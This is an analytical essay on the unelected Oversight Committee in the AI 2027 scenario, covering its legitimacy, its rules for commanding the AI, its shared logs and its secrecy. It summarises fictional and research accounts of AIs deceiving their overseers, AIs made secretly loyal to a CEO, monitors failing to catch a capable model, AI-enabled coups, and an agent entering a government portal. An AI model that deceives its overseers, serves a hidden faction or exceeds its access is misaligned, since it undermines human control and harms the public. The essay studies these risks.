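The committee does badly on **authorisation**, because Congress passed no law to create it and no voter chose it. There are ways to authorise a decision besides an election. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to Ireland, where 99 citizens chosen at random considered whether to change the law on abortion. The whole electorate then approved their recommendation in a referendum before it took effect. The nearest equivalent in the scenario is the election of November 2028, which the Vice President wins easily. But he has told voters little about the committee, so their votes can hardly count as approval of it.

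The White House publicly justified the committee by saying that OpenBrain had been out of control. That reason might satisfy Rost's test as a case for oversight, but it doesn't explain why OpenBrain's own leaders should do much of the overseeing.

Rost calls a body accountable if someone can see what it does, demand reasons for it in a proper forum, and impose consequences. The regulation of medical AI gets a rating of "strong" because manufacturers submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a device, and the agency can later recall it or withdraw permission to sell it. The Oversight Committee has no regulator above it. In October 2027 Congress can still summon members and cut off money, and OpenBrain's board can dismiss executives, so "strained" would be a fair rating. By late 2028 the rating would probably be "failing", because Congress could do little if the members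 agreed among themselves and all the AIs were on their side.

The committee looks best when judged by its results. In the slowdown ending, poverty disappears even in developing countries, medicine advances every week, and the United States and China avoid a war. Nobody knew these results in October 2027, so they can't have given the committee the right to decide then, although a defender could say that people who live this well have little reason to care how the committee began. The race ending starts with the same committee and ends in human extinction. Judging by results therefore means approving of the committee or condemning it depending on two votes, which measures its luck and judgement more than its right to rule. Public satisfaction is also poor evidence, since by 2029 the AI is skilled enough at public relations to smooth over much of the dissent.

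The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost's test asks whether people have a practical way to challenge and overturn decisions that affect them. American defendants who receive a risk score from secret software fall short, with a rating of "strained", even though they can appeal to a higher court. People living under the Oversight Committee have no comparable recourse. The 2028 election is mostly fair because enough committee members vote to keep it fair, and they could have voted the other way.

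In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a President can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence is effective at everything, including domestic political struggles. He was answering a version of the objection that Americans already live with a President who can launch nuclear weapons.

In Rost's ratings, legitimacy and freedom from arbitrary power come under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down an AI, and the committee fits this pattern. The evidence is weak because Rost is the paper's only author, also designed the test, and rated only six cases. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis and can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of badly designed institutions, both of which affect the committee.

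### Critics of the committee and critics of the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues criticize the committee they invented. One lesson they draw from the scenario is that a small group in full control of superintelligence could seize total power and then ignore the law, the public and its former allies. They also warn that a few company leaders and officials will make pivotal decisions with little oversight.

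Kokotajlo has gone further in interviews, telling Rodriguez that nobody should want "giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs, or maybe one president". He told Lawfare that building an obedient superintelligence would be "a power grab" even if it worked perfectly, because whoever it obeyed might be able to take over the country. He also distrusts relying on a government regulator, since regulators are only a few people who may lack expertise or come under the companies' influence. He was speaking generally, but the Oversight Committee is also only a few people, and company leaders are already among them. His remedy in *AI 2040* is to publish AI research and spread the most advanced projects across several countries.

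A separate complaint is that AI 2027 shouldn't have put such a body in charge in its hopeful ending. Readers, including some with real power, might come to see a committee of executives and officials as the sensible alternative to extinction. The scenario's disclaimers answer the charge that it advocates this outcome, but they can't control what readers take from the story. Still, a forecast that left out unelected power because it was objectionable would be less useful as a warning.

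A better criticism is that *AI 2027* may underestimate Congress. In the scenario, lawmakers hold hearings and send money to people who have lost their jobs, but never pass a law to control OpenBrain. Kokotajlo now has a similar doubt about *AI 2040*, in which almost nothing important happens before a deal with China. He told Lawfare that he possibly regrets this, because domestic demand for regulation is already strong, and serious American rules might come first and make the deal easier to reach.

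## How the committee commands the AI and checks its own members

The Oversight Committee can govern without a clear mandate as long as the AI obeys it, which is still uncertain in November 2027. The Spec is vague about whose orders count. Its wording seems to imply a chain of command with OpenBrain's leaders at the top, but they now share the project with the President, his officials and the heads of rival companies. In AI 2027, the committee responds with rules on changing the Spec, ranking orders, protecting the goals of later AIs and reading the logs of what members ask the AI.

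### How a company document comes to govern a country

At that point the Spec applies to AIs that mostly do research inside one company. It later affects everyone else because those AIs build their successors. Safer-2 works on Safer-3, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, and the Pentagon gets first claim on the new robots. By October copies of Safer-4 inside the government are managing the economic transition, and by 2029 the government has a superintelligent surveillance system. By then, the Spec's line about whose orders come first determines who commands much of the army and the civil service.

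Nobody could take over an ordinary government by editing a document, because people have to carry out the orders and some would refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even a dictator never holds all the power himself, because he needs soldiers, officials and workers. If AI can replace these people, he no longer needs to persuade them.

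It also makes their beliefs much less varied, since thousands of copies of one AI share the same values. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a future in which the values of "one to 10 minds" direct everything. He added that nobody can currently choose those values, because nobody has solved alignment.

The committee therefore has this power only if OpenBrain's training works. In the race ending, OpenBrain still has a Spec, but Agent-5 follows principles that Agent-4 designed, so amending the Spec would achieve nothing. The slowdown ending relies on a new training method that gives Safer-2 the intended goals, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their technical assumptions there are optimistic.

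### Changing the Spec

The full committee must approve changes to the Spec. This rule mainly guards against secret loyalties, in which AIs are covertly disposed to serve one person or group. Without this rule, a few executives and security staff could add secret instructions to the Spec, and the AIs would work for them while still claiming to obey the company and the government.

The scenario doesn't specify whether sign-off requires every member to agree or only a vote of the whole committee. If it requires unanimity, and each member independently agrees to a sensible change with probability 0.95, the change passes with probability 0.95^*n*, where *n* is the number of members. That is 60% with ten members and 36% with twenty. For twenty members to approve it nine times out of ten, each would have to agree about 99.5% of the time.

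The same arithmetic makes a power grab very difficult if members vote independently. If each member had an even chance of accepting a change that favoured one faction, ten members would all accept it about once in a thousand attempts. But members of the same faction will tend to vote together. If the executives and the officials each voted as a bloc, the sensible change would pass 90% of the time and the one favouring a faction 25% of the time.

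Unanimity also preserves any mistakes already in the Spec. In March 2028 the members ask whether they need safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry. Under unanimity, any member who hoped to gain from the lack of safeguards could block them. A simple majority could add them more easily, but it could also rewrite the Spec in its own favour.

### Whose orders the AI follows

According to a footnote from AI Futures Project, project leaders' orders override other people's in the project, and orders that the committee formally approves override those of individual leaders. This stops a CEO from overriding a vote he has lost. It should also stop the President from taking sole command, although he oversees the whole structure and is commander-in-chief. The scenario doesn't explain what a military AI would do if he and the committee gave it opposite orders.

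Forethought gives an example of how dangerous this gap could be. A country under pressure from a rival rushes to deploy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots follow illegal orders that could enable a coup. OpenBrain's early Spec for Agent-1 included "don't break the law", but readers never learn whether that outranks a formal order from the committee.

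The committee decided what to do about Agent-4 by six votes to four, so a formal order may need only a majority. If so, a majority could get around the rule that every member must agree to change the Spec by giving the AI an order instead.

Under the remaining rule on commands, AIs shouldn't help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without this rule, a CEO with temporary authority could make his power permanent by ordering current AIs to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so an AI trained only to obey the law might help.

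This rule is powerful because AIs do nearly all the research, so a plotter could hardly build the next system without them. But its strength depends on what counts as approval, because a majority that could approve the change by formal order would not need to hide it. The rule also fails if the current AI is already secretly loyal, since that AI would only pretend to follow it. People can detect this pretence in Safer-1 and Safer-2 by reading their English reasoning. Safer-3 is transparent to Safer-2 but not to people, so from February 2028 the human overseers have to rely on one AI's account of another.

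### What the shared logs can catch

All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models. A member who asked Safer-3 how to force out the President would have to expect the President's staff to see the question. He could still plot in person with a few allies, but without superintelligent advice.

The logs offer much less protection against a majority. If eleven of the twenty members openly used the AI to exclude the other nine, the nine could read all the logs and still be outvoted. They could warn people outside the committee, but that would help only while those people had enough power to respond.

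The logs would also be far too long for people to read. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed, doing 30 million days' worth of human thinking every day. Only some of this would appear in the logs, but members would still need AI assistants to search them. If those assistants were also copies of Safer-3, and Safer-3 was secretly loyal to someone, it would be searching for evidence against itself.

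The rule exempts consumer data to protect privacy. AI Futures Project argues that this is harmless because consumers don't yet have the most powerful models. That argument becomes less convincing in May 2028, when the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. A member could then presumably ask for political advice through an ordinary consumer account. The advice would be worse than the full Safer-4's, but the other members wouldn't see it.

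A real government would probably resist sharing logs this widely. Technology executives and their staff could read the President's questions about war with China, and he could reasonably ask for an exception for military secrets. That exception would give him a private superintelligent adviser, which the rule is meant to prevent.

### The 2028 election

The logs are most useful in March 2028, as the primaries begin. Safer-3 could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the committee members don't all support the same candidate. Because of the logs, no member can secretly get Safer-3's help for a favourite, so they have to argue openly about what help to allow.

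Some members say the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, because this would help it serve the public as well as win votes. Others reply that the same argument applies to the other candidates. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access, partly from principle and partly because members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if they learn that the committee has chosen the winner. Safer-3 can easily provide a version that the campaigns can't misuse.

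Few committee members support the opposition candidate, but in September enough members vote to treat both candidates equally. Both can have the AI write speeches, and the opposition candidate can get the same advice as the President on handling crises and choosing popular policies. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this could help him stop the President from taking credit for the ideas.

Both sides have equal access to the AI's excellent advice, but only the administration can act on it by, for example, signing a treaty. The Vice President is far behind in March and five points ahead in September, after the administration has released more information, slowed the arms build-up and made peace with China. The public version of Safer-4 is also instructed to improve public sentiment about AI, which probably helps the party that has been in charge of it.

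The arrangement is fragile because the committee's rules don't require it. The logs expose secret help for one candidate, but a majority could have voted to give that help openly. In March 2028, fear of Congress and the courts restrains members, when people still do most of the work of government and the robot army barely exists. By the 2032 presidential election, the AIs could be running so much of the government and armed forces that this fear would no longer restrain them.

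### Research on AI-enabled coups

Forethought's report, published twelve days after the scenario, examines the same danger in more detail. It identifies three conditions that make a coup more likely: AIs that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, AIs that are secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities that help with seizing power, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Each condition makes the others easier to bring about. For example, AIs that openly obey a CEO can build successors that are secretly loyal to him, and those successors can give his rivals bad advice.

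The most direct routes to a coup use military AI. Someone could exploit a badly designed chain of command, rely on secret loyalties in military systems, hack those systems, or secretly build a separate force. AI could also assist an ordinary coup or help an elected leader dismantle democracy gradually. Plotters wouldn't have to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

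One of Forethought's illustrations resembles the slowdown ending. In 2030 the US government combines advanced AI development into one project and puts Nathan Reeves, a fictional scientist, in charge. Reeves replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. He reasons much like OpenBrain's executives, who tell themselves they must act before the President does.

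The table compares Forethought's main safeguards with the committee's arrangements.

| What Forethought recommends | What the committee has |
|---|---|
| AIs that follow the law and refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties | AIs that shouldn't help with unapproved changes to later AIs' goals |
| Audits of models, training data and code, and testing by several independent groups | Outside researchers who have joined OpenBrain, but no stated audit by an independent body |
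| Security that works even against senior executives | Shared logs and sign-off on the Spec |
| Sharing information about the AI's abilities, its Spec and the use of computing power | Logs open to members, their staff and their AI assistants |
| Giving several independent groups access to powerful AI | Equal access for the two parties, then a weaker public version |
| Military AI from several suppliers, with no one person directing enough of it for a coup | One dominant American project, and no stated limit on military command |
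| No single central project unless it is needed to reduce other risks | A single central project |

The committee is best at guarding against a dishonest insider who acts alone, and worst at preventing the concentration of power that would make a coup by several members possible. A defender could cite the exception in Forethought's advice on centralisation, because OpenBrain needs its rivals' computing power to recover the lead it gave up for safety. That is a good reason for a central project in the story, but Forethought also wants governments to protect any such project against a coup, including by building technical expertise in the legislature so that outsiders can understand what the project is doing.

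Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while taking power. But it argues that some safeguards don't depend on one person's consent, and that leaders have a reason to accept limits while they don't know who will win. This uncertainty may explain why ambitious members accept the logs in November 2027, when any of them could become the victim of another's plot. They would have less reason to keep the logs once one faction was clearly winning.

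### A CEO who acts before the committee exists

The committee's rules also come too late if someone has already corrupted the AI. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 AI Futures Project story by Alex Kastner, adds an ambitious CEO to the AI 2027 timeline. In August 2027, he fears that the government is about to push him aside. He has access to an unmonitored copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request, and he uses an investigation into spies as cover to get it the permissions it needs. It then makes OpenBrain's AIs secretly loyal to him.

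When the President creates an Oversight Committee later that year, it removes the CEO's special access and makes company decisions by vote. Some members consider seizing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 is loyal to the CEO and makes Agent-5 loyal to him too. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and have their own AIs inspect Agent-5, but it is too capable for those AIs to catch. The AIs keep working for the CEO while the members believe they share power through their votes. He ends up ruling, with the President as a figurehead.

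The outcome depends on the AIs acquiring the goals their developers intend, and on nobody being able to reliably check what those goals are. Kastner acknowledges that these two assumptions are in tension. OpenBrain must also have a commanding lead, and the CEO must want to take over. Members of the AI Futures team put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. They would give a higher figure if it included takeovers by small groups.

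In a LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI would be enough. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that it could multiply the odds of success by ten at most, which would raise a 1% chance to about 9%. The reader also noted that a loyal AI could cause trouble in many other ways. The objection is reasonable for speeches and social media, but it is weaker if the AI also writes the software for weapons, as it does in Kastner's story.

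A plotter also has to trust the AI. Kastner points out that an AI serving the CEO would look the same from outside as one that was exploiting him and planned to betray him later. A comment in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to give it a great deal of control and can't easily use people to restrain it, so a misaligned AI could take the power for itself. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but not one who believes his engineers have solved alignment.

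Kastner's story is a serious objection to relying on the committee's rules alone, because a rule about future changes can't remove a loyalty the AI already has. The slowdown ending offers some protection because OpenBrain abandons Agent-4's design and goes back to an AI whose reasoning people can read, which makes secret loyalties harder to maintain. But OpenBrain also uses Agent-4 to help train that replacement. If a CEO had already corrupted Agent-4, Agent-4 could pass the loyalty on.

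Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent all this more easily than it could prevent misalignment. Companies would have to be more transparent early on, and nobody inside them should have access to powerful AIs that don't follow the Spec. Monitoring would have to cover every employee, including the CEO, before AIs could hide their goals and shape their successors. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. The committee's shared logs follow the same principle, and they might have stopped the CEO in Kastner's scenario if OpenBrain had introduced them by July 2027.

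### Giving up power or keeping it

In the slowdown ending, the committee controls the AIs but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last, because people would eventually notice how much power the committee has and demand it back. AI would be so cheap by then that ordinary citizens could use it to investigate who runs their country. The committee could prevent this only by denying the public honest AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider denying it permanently a way of subverting democracy. The members must therefore eventually either give up their power or use it to end democratic control.

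The committee might give up its control because some members want power to be widely shared. If other members began to plot, these members could alert Congress or the press. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that Congress would then have real influence, because a divided committee couldn't use the AIs for one side only. Undecided members might not want to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could then pass to Congress and eventually return to the public.

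The weak point in this argument is the claim that a split in the committee would keep the AIs neutral. The AIs rank the committee's formal orders above those of any single leader. If a majority can approve a formal order, an eleven-to-nine split would give the eleven control of the AIs. The AIs would stay neutral only if formal orders needed much broader support or if the Spec told them to refuse orders to subvert democracy, and the scenario mentions neither condition.

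The authors give several reasons why the committee might keep its power:

- Some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing control, and would fight democracy if they expected to win. They could remove or outvote colleagues who objected, or buy them off with a somewhat larger share of power.
- Members who broke the law or behaved badly on their way up might fear exposure. If many people had access to superintelligence, someone could ask it the right questions about the past.
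- The AI could make a takeover unusually safe and easy. It might forecast a very low risk of failure, avoid violence, or shape public opinion so that elections always produced the result the committee wanted.

A committee that chose this path could probably keep its power indefinitely. AI Futures Project adds that the outcome could be partly democratic if reluctant members won concessions and passed some of their share on to larger groups. It calls both outcomes plausible and gives no probabilities. It expects that Safer-4 would have foreseen the struggle, so by 2030 the members would know who had won even if the public didn't.

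Others connected with the project describe the result more harshly. Rodriguez and Cox summarise AI 2027 as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which leaves no room for the committee to give up its power. Kastner's story calls the committee's concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. The team's later plan, *AI 2040*, is meant to keep the whole process reversible.

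The comparison with C. S. Lewis's Conditioners suggests that even well-meaning committee members would be a problem. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argued that humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including those not yet born. He worried that the Conditioners, who could choose everyone else's values, would have no standard left for choosing except their own impulses, even if they weren't wicked.

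Oversight Committee members face a similar difficulty when they put off deciding whose interests the Spec should serve. But superintelligence also raises questions that somebody has to answer, such as what rights digital minds should have and whether parents may use AI to ensure that their children never lose their faith. The comparison fits daily life in 2029 less well, when the government lets most people find their own way through the changes. The committee has the power to remake human nature, as Lewis's Conditioners deliberately do, but seems not to use it much.

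### Whether the rules produce the good outcome

Even before the committee has these rules, some of the people who could seize the AI in November 2027 are not ruthless enough to try. Others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment researchers who are trying to save their lives. The rules make it much harder for one member to plot alone, and they prevent secret campaign advice. Without them, the committee would be considerably more dangerous.

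The committee's rules can't explain why the majority behaves well. Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept this when they attribute the ending partly to luck and to the right people winning power struggles. The good outcome therefore depends mostly on what the scenario assumes about the members.

Every constitution depends on people who are willing to uphold it. Ordinarily, these include thousands of judges, officers and officials, and a plotter would need many of them to cooperate. The committee has between ten and twenty members, and the AIs that replace everyone else follow its orders.

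The scenario contains a technology that could have restrained the committee's majority. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs agree to design Consensus-1, an AI that will enforce the treaty between the two countries whatever orders or retraining it later receives. New chips will run only Consensus-1. The committee could have asked for similar protection for American elections, so that no later committee vote could turn the AIs against those elections. A permanent rule would be risky because nobody could correct a mistake in it, but a narrow rule about holding elections and obeying their results would leave most decisions open. However, the members would have had to approve the rule, and by July those who expected to win the power struggle had a strong reason to refuse.

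## What the committee keeps from the public, Congress and allies

Outsiders can't read the logs that committee members use to watch one another, so they depend on the committee's announcements or on leaks. Much of this secrecy began before the committee did. OpenBrain is already hiding its best work in January 2027, nine months before the vote on Agent-4.

### The silo

In AI 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 and restricts knowledge of its full abilities to a silo of 200 company staff and 50 government officials.

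| OpenBrain staff | Number | Government officials | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 140 | White House | 15 |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 | Defense Department | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 15 | Energy Department | 10 |
| Executives | 10 | CISA, the cybersecurity agency | 10 |
| Alignment researchers | 10 | AI safety institute | 5 |

Over half of these 250 people work on making the AI more capable, and one in 25 works on alignment. The list includes nobody from Congress, the courts or an allied government. The project has several spies, often people China can coerce because their families live there. China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the last spy is caught through wiretaps in August. Congress seems to hear about Agent-4 from the *New York Times* in October.

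Safety researchers had long worried about AI that automates AI research, because a company could use it internally and advance faster than anyone could follow. OpenBrain cites that same danger as a reason not to inform the public.

In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public, a cheaper and weaker version of a system it has had since March. AI makes algorithmic progress four times faster in March and ten times faster in June, so when the public is four months behind, it is missing 16 to 40 months' worth of progress at the pace of human researchers without AI.

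America's allies learn little more. Britain's AI institute sees nothing because OpenBrain's promise to share models doesn't cover those it uses only internally. The European Union is behind because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to some copies of Agent-3, hoping for goodwill in case of a conflict with China. A month later, Agent-4 replaces Agent-3 as the best system. When the memo leaks, the allies realise they have been looking at obsolete models.

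The real British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested leading systems since November 2023 and has published its findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but its access is still limited. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word. In both the story and reality, the institute sees what the company agrees to show it. In the story, a promise that covered internal use as well as release would have closed the gap that OpenBrain exploits.

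### What the committee hides itself

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the White House announces after the leak that the government now oversees OpenBrain, so the public knows that some kind of oversight exists but learns little more. At town halls in September 2028, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of "national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4". This description leaves out the technology executives and the President.

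His opponent demands both more information and congressional control. The reply that Congress is too slow applies only to the demand for control, since the committee could publish a list of its members without slowing anything down.

AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that nobody tells the public that its version of Safer-4 has instructions to improve sentiment. The scenario doesn't identify who wrote them. If they count as a change to the Spec, the full committee must have approved them. If the AI improved sentiment simply by being useful, as a defender could say, the committee would have no reason to hide the instructions. The secrecy also matters because voters are asking this AI for advice six months before an election.

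A larger secret is that the published treaty with China is a decoy. The President knows this because Safer-4 tells the White House about its private bargain with the Chinese AI, but the American public celebrates the treaty without knowing. Treaties normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and unless the White House briefed the senators, they would be voting on only part of the agreement. The White House has a serious reason for silence, because Beijing would learn from disclosure that its own AI had betrayed it, but the same reason would apply to almost any secret deal, however bad its terms.

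Some secrecy lasts into 2029. By then, most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". According to AI Futures Project, the questions society still has to settle include what the government may keep secret indefinitely.

### The case for secrecy

The theft of Agent-2 is the best argument for keeping the project closed. In AI 2027, the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. Each additional person with access gives thieves another possible insider. Algorithmic secrets are even harder to protect, since a researcher can carry them out in his head.

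Misuse is another concern. Outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, after some retraining, can guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights might be able to destroy civilisation. Speed also matters to the committee, because public hearings on Agent-4 could use up much of a two-month lead, and announcing its abilities might make DeepCent race harder.

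These arguments justify protecting the weights, and perhaps the training methods, but not hiding what the AI can do, how the committee votes or who belongs to it. The thieves needed a password, which a public list of Agent-2's abilities would not have given them. OpenBrain later makes theft much harder by closing fast internet connections from its datacentres, which it could have done without withholding information from anyone.

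Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would intensify the race. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published the same month as the scenario, he explains why he changed his mind. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn by spying what the American public doesn't know. This argument is weaker for other American companies, which can't spy as well as a state and might learn something useful from a rival's disclosures.

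He also expects a company's leaders to have less respectable motives, including fear that the public will turn against them and that the government will shut the company down. Fear of being shut down is not a good reason for secrecy in a democracy, because elected representatives are supposed to be able to stop a dangerous project.

The same fear gives a company a reason to tell the President. He may shut the project down if he first hears about it from a whistleblower, but he is more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor if the company has already asked him to help keep the technology from China. The officials on the Oversight Committee may therefore be poor substitutes for outside scrutiny, because they are helping to keep the secret and would also be blamed for it.

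### The case against secrecy

Secrecy leaves few people able to catch mistakes. AI Futures Project says the outside researchers who help expose Agent-4 add expertise and also reduce groupthink, because they come from many schools of thought.

DeepCent's case shows what can happen without them. In January 2028 the company needs a way to align its AI without losing time, and it chooses one that everyone present thinks will probably work. The method fails, and by June the AI's misaligned successor is running much of China's military and advising its government.

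Kokotajlo estimates in his essay that opening the research would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. That probably overstates the benefit, since much of the extra effort would be repetitive or poor. According to a footnote in the scenario, somebody can find an expert willing to call almost any AI method safe. Publicity would give OpenBrain's executives more such experts to quote, but it would let other experts answer them before the vote, which the closed meeting in October 2027 hardly allows.

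Kokotajlo accepts that, even with openness, the same small and biased committee would make the decision, though after hearing more views. But voters and Congress would know what it had decided, and could punish it for ignoring a warning.

Competition would make such rapid progress harder to hide, because customers and investors want to see results, but it would not force a company to reveal a system that it used only for its own research, which is how OpenBrain uses Agent-4. Some people doubt that a company could hide this progress. A commenter in a discussion of *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* thought a sudden jump in AI ability unlikely and expected plenty of competition instead.

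### Leaks as a check

The story has no formal route for outside scrutiny, so scrutiny depends on leaks. One leak leads to the committee's creation, and in March 2028 the threat of another helps persuade its members to give both parties equal access to the AI.

Leaks by employees are an unreliable check on this secrecy. By May 2027, OpenBrain had sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they would become whistleblowers. Automation further reduces the number of people who could leak. Kokotajlo contrasts a secret AI project with two Google projects that needed more people, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon). Employees helped bring both to public attention.

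The committee's shared logs partly make up for this secrecy, because they give every member and many staff proof of what the others have asked the AI to do. But that proof is of little use once Congress is too weak to act on a leak.

### The Interim Committee of 1945

The American government has given a small secret group a say over a decisive technology before. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the atomic bomb and on what should follow it. It had eight members:

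- Stimson, who chaired it, and his deputy George Harrison, the president of an insurance company
- James Byrnes, who represented President Truman and soon became Secretary of State
- Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and William Clayton of the State Department
- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, scientists who ran wartime research

On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Executives from four companies that had helped build the bomb's factories attended that day but had no votes. The members asked them how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up. Bard later changed his mind and argued in a memo for warning Japan first.

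Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project. The Army hid the project's cost in its budget, and from 1944 officials told a few leaders of each chamber what the money was for. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, dropped an inquiry into the project because Stimson asked him to. He learned the details only after he became President. Kokotajlo writes that the project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is broadly right, since Soviet spies inside the project knew far more than almost any American legislator, but it is slightly too simple because those few leaders had been told.

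The Oversight Committee resembles the Interim Committee of 1945 in its small size, its fear of a foreign rival and its distance from Congress. It is more open in one respect, since the White House announces that the government has stepped in, whereas the public in June 1945 didn't know about the bomb. But the Interim Committee only gave advice, and none of its members owned the bomb or stood to lose a company if the project stopped.

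The Interim Committee of 1945 was temporary, as its name indicated. Its members prepared public statements and a bill for controlling atomic energy after the war. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a long technical account of the bomb project. Congress then spent months debating who should be in charge, set aside the committee's bill, and created a civilian commission in 1946. Using the bomb revealed that it existed, so the largest secret could not last. The Oversight Committee, by contrast, can use superintelligence for years without revealing who commands it, and no law or deadline requires the committee to hand over control.

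### Disclosure in 2026

Real companies have been more open about their failures than OpenBrain, though often late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. A company needs some time to work out what its agent did. But like Britain in the scenario, Australia depended on a foreign company to tell it about an AI that affected its interests, in this case inside its own systems.

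The case is weak evidence for the forecast of a silo, because OpenAI reported the incident and kept it quiet for weeks rather than most of a year. The incident also concerned an agent's behaviour, whereas the silo mainly hides capabilities. Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed.

Companies also publish much that OpenBrain would hide, including documents setting out how their AIs should behave and reports on pre-release tests. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic asks for a law requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and test reports, which it says would inform the public and policymakers while leaving companies free to move quickly.

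California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so entering a portal, as in the Medicare case, probably wouldn't count. If the deadlines had applied to that case, OpenAI would have missed New York's, and it would also have missed California's 15-day limit if it found out before 26 August.

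Agent-4 might meet the definition, which includes an AI that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain has its office in San Francisco, so it could be covered. Its lawyers would presumably say that the evidence was too circumstantial. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which addresses the loophole that left out the British institute.

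Even so, these reports would go to a state emergency office and be exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to legislators or the federal government, but the public would see little. If the Defense Department classified the work on Agent-4, state law could not compel OpenBrain to reveal it.

California also protects some whistleblowers. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents may report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not punish him for it. The law doesn't protect sending a memo to a newspaper, as the whistleblower in AI 2027 does. Reporting through one of the protected channels might have been safer for him, but it would not have produced the public outcry that leads to the committee.

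In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators embedded at OpenBrain could have read the memo about Agent-4 before it leaked, but their value would depend on what they could tell others. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. If evaluators at OpenBrain had needed the company's permission to speak, they could have known about the memo without being free to tell anyone outside.

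### The authors' proposals

AI 2027 refers readers to an op-ed for a sample of its authors' policies, apparently TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which Kokotajlo wrote with the policy analyst Dean Ball. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but both thought the public knew too little about frontier AI development. The op-ed proposes measures that could be laws or voluntary commitments.

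| Proposal | What it could have changed in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a company first observes a major new ability | Congress would have known about Agent-4's abilities in September 2027 |
| Publish the goals and rules that an AI is trained to follow | Voters could have learned of the instructions to improve sentiment |
| Publish the safety case, with sensitive parts removed | Outside experts could have challenged OpenBrain's claims before the leak |
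| Protect employees who report violations or extreme risks | The safety team could have gone outside the company earlier |

The op-ed's proposal is modest in some respects. Companies would not have to explain how they achieved a new ability, a government institute could announce it without naming them, and no regulator would have to approve a safety case. A company could therefore publish an alarming document and continue development. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass instead favour having developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. These reports could include details too sensitive to publish, but the public would have to trust the recipients.

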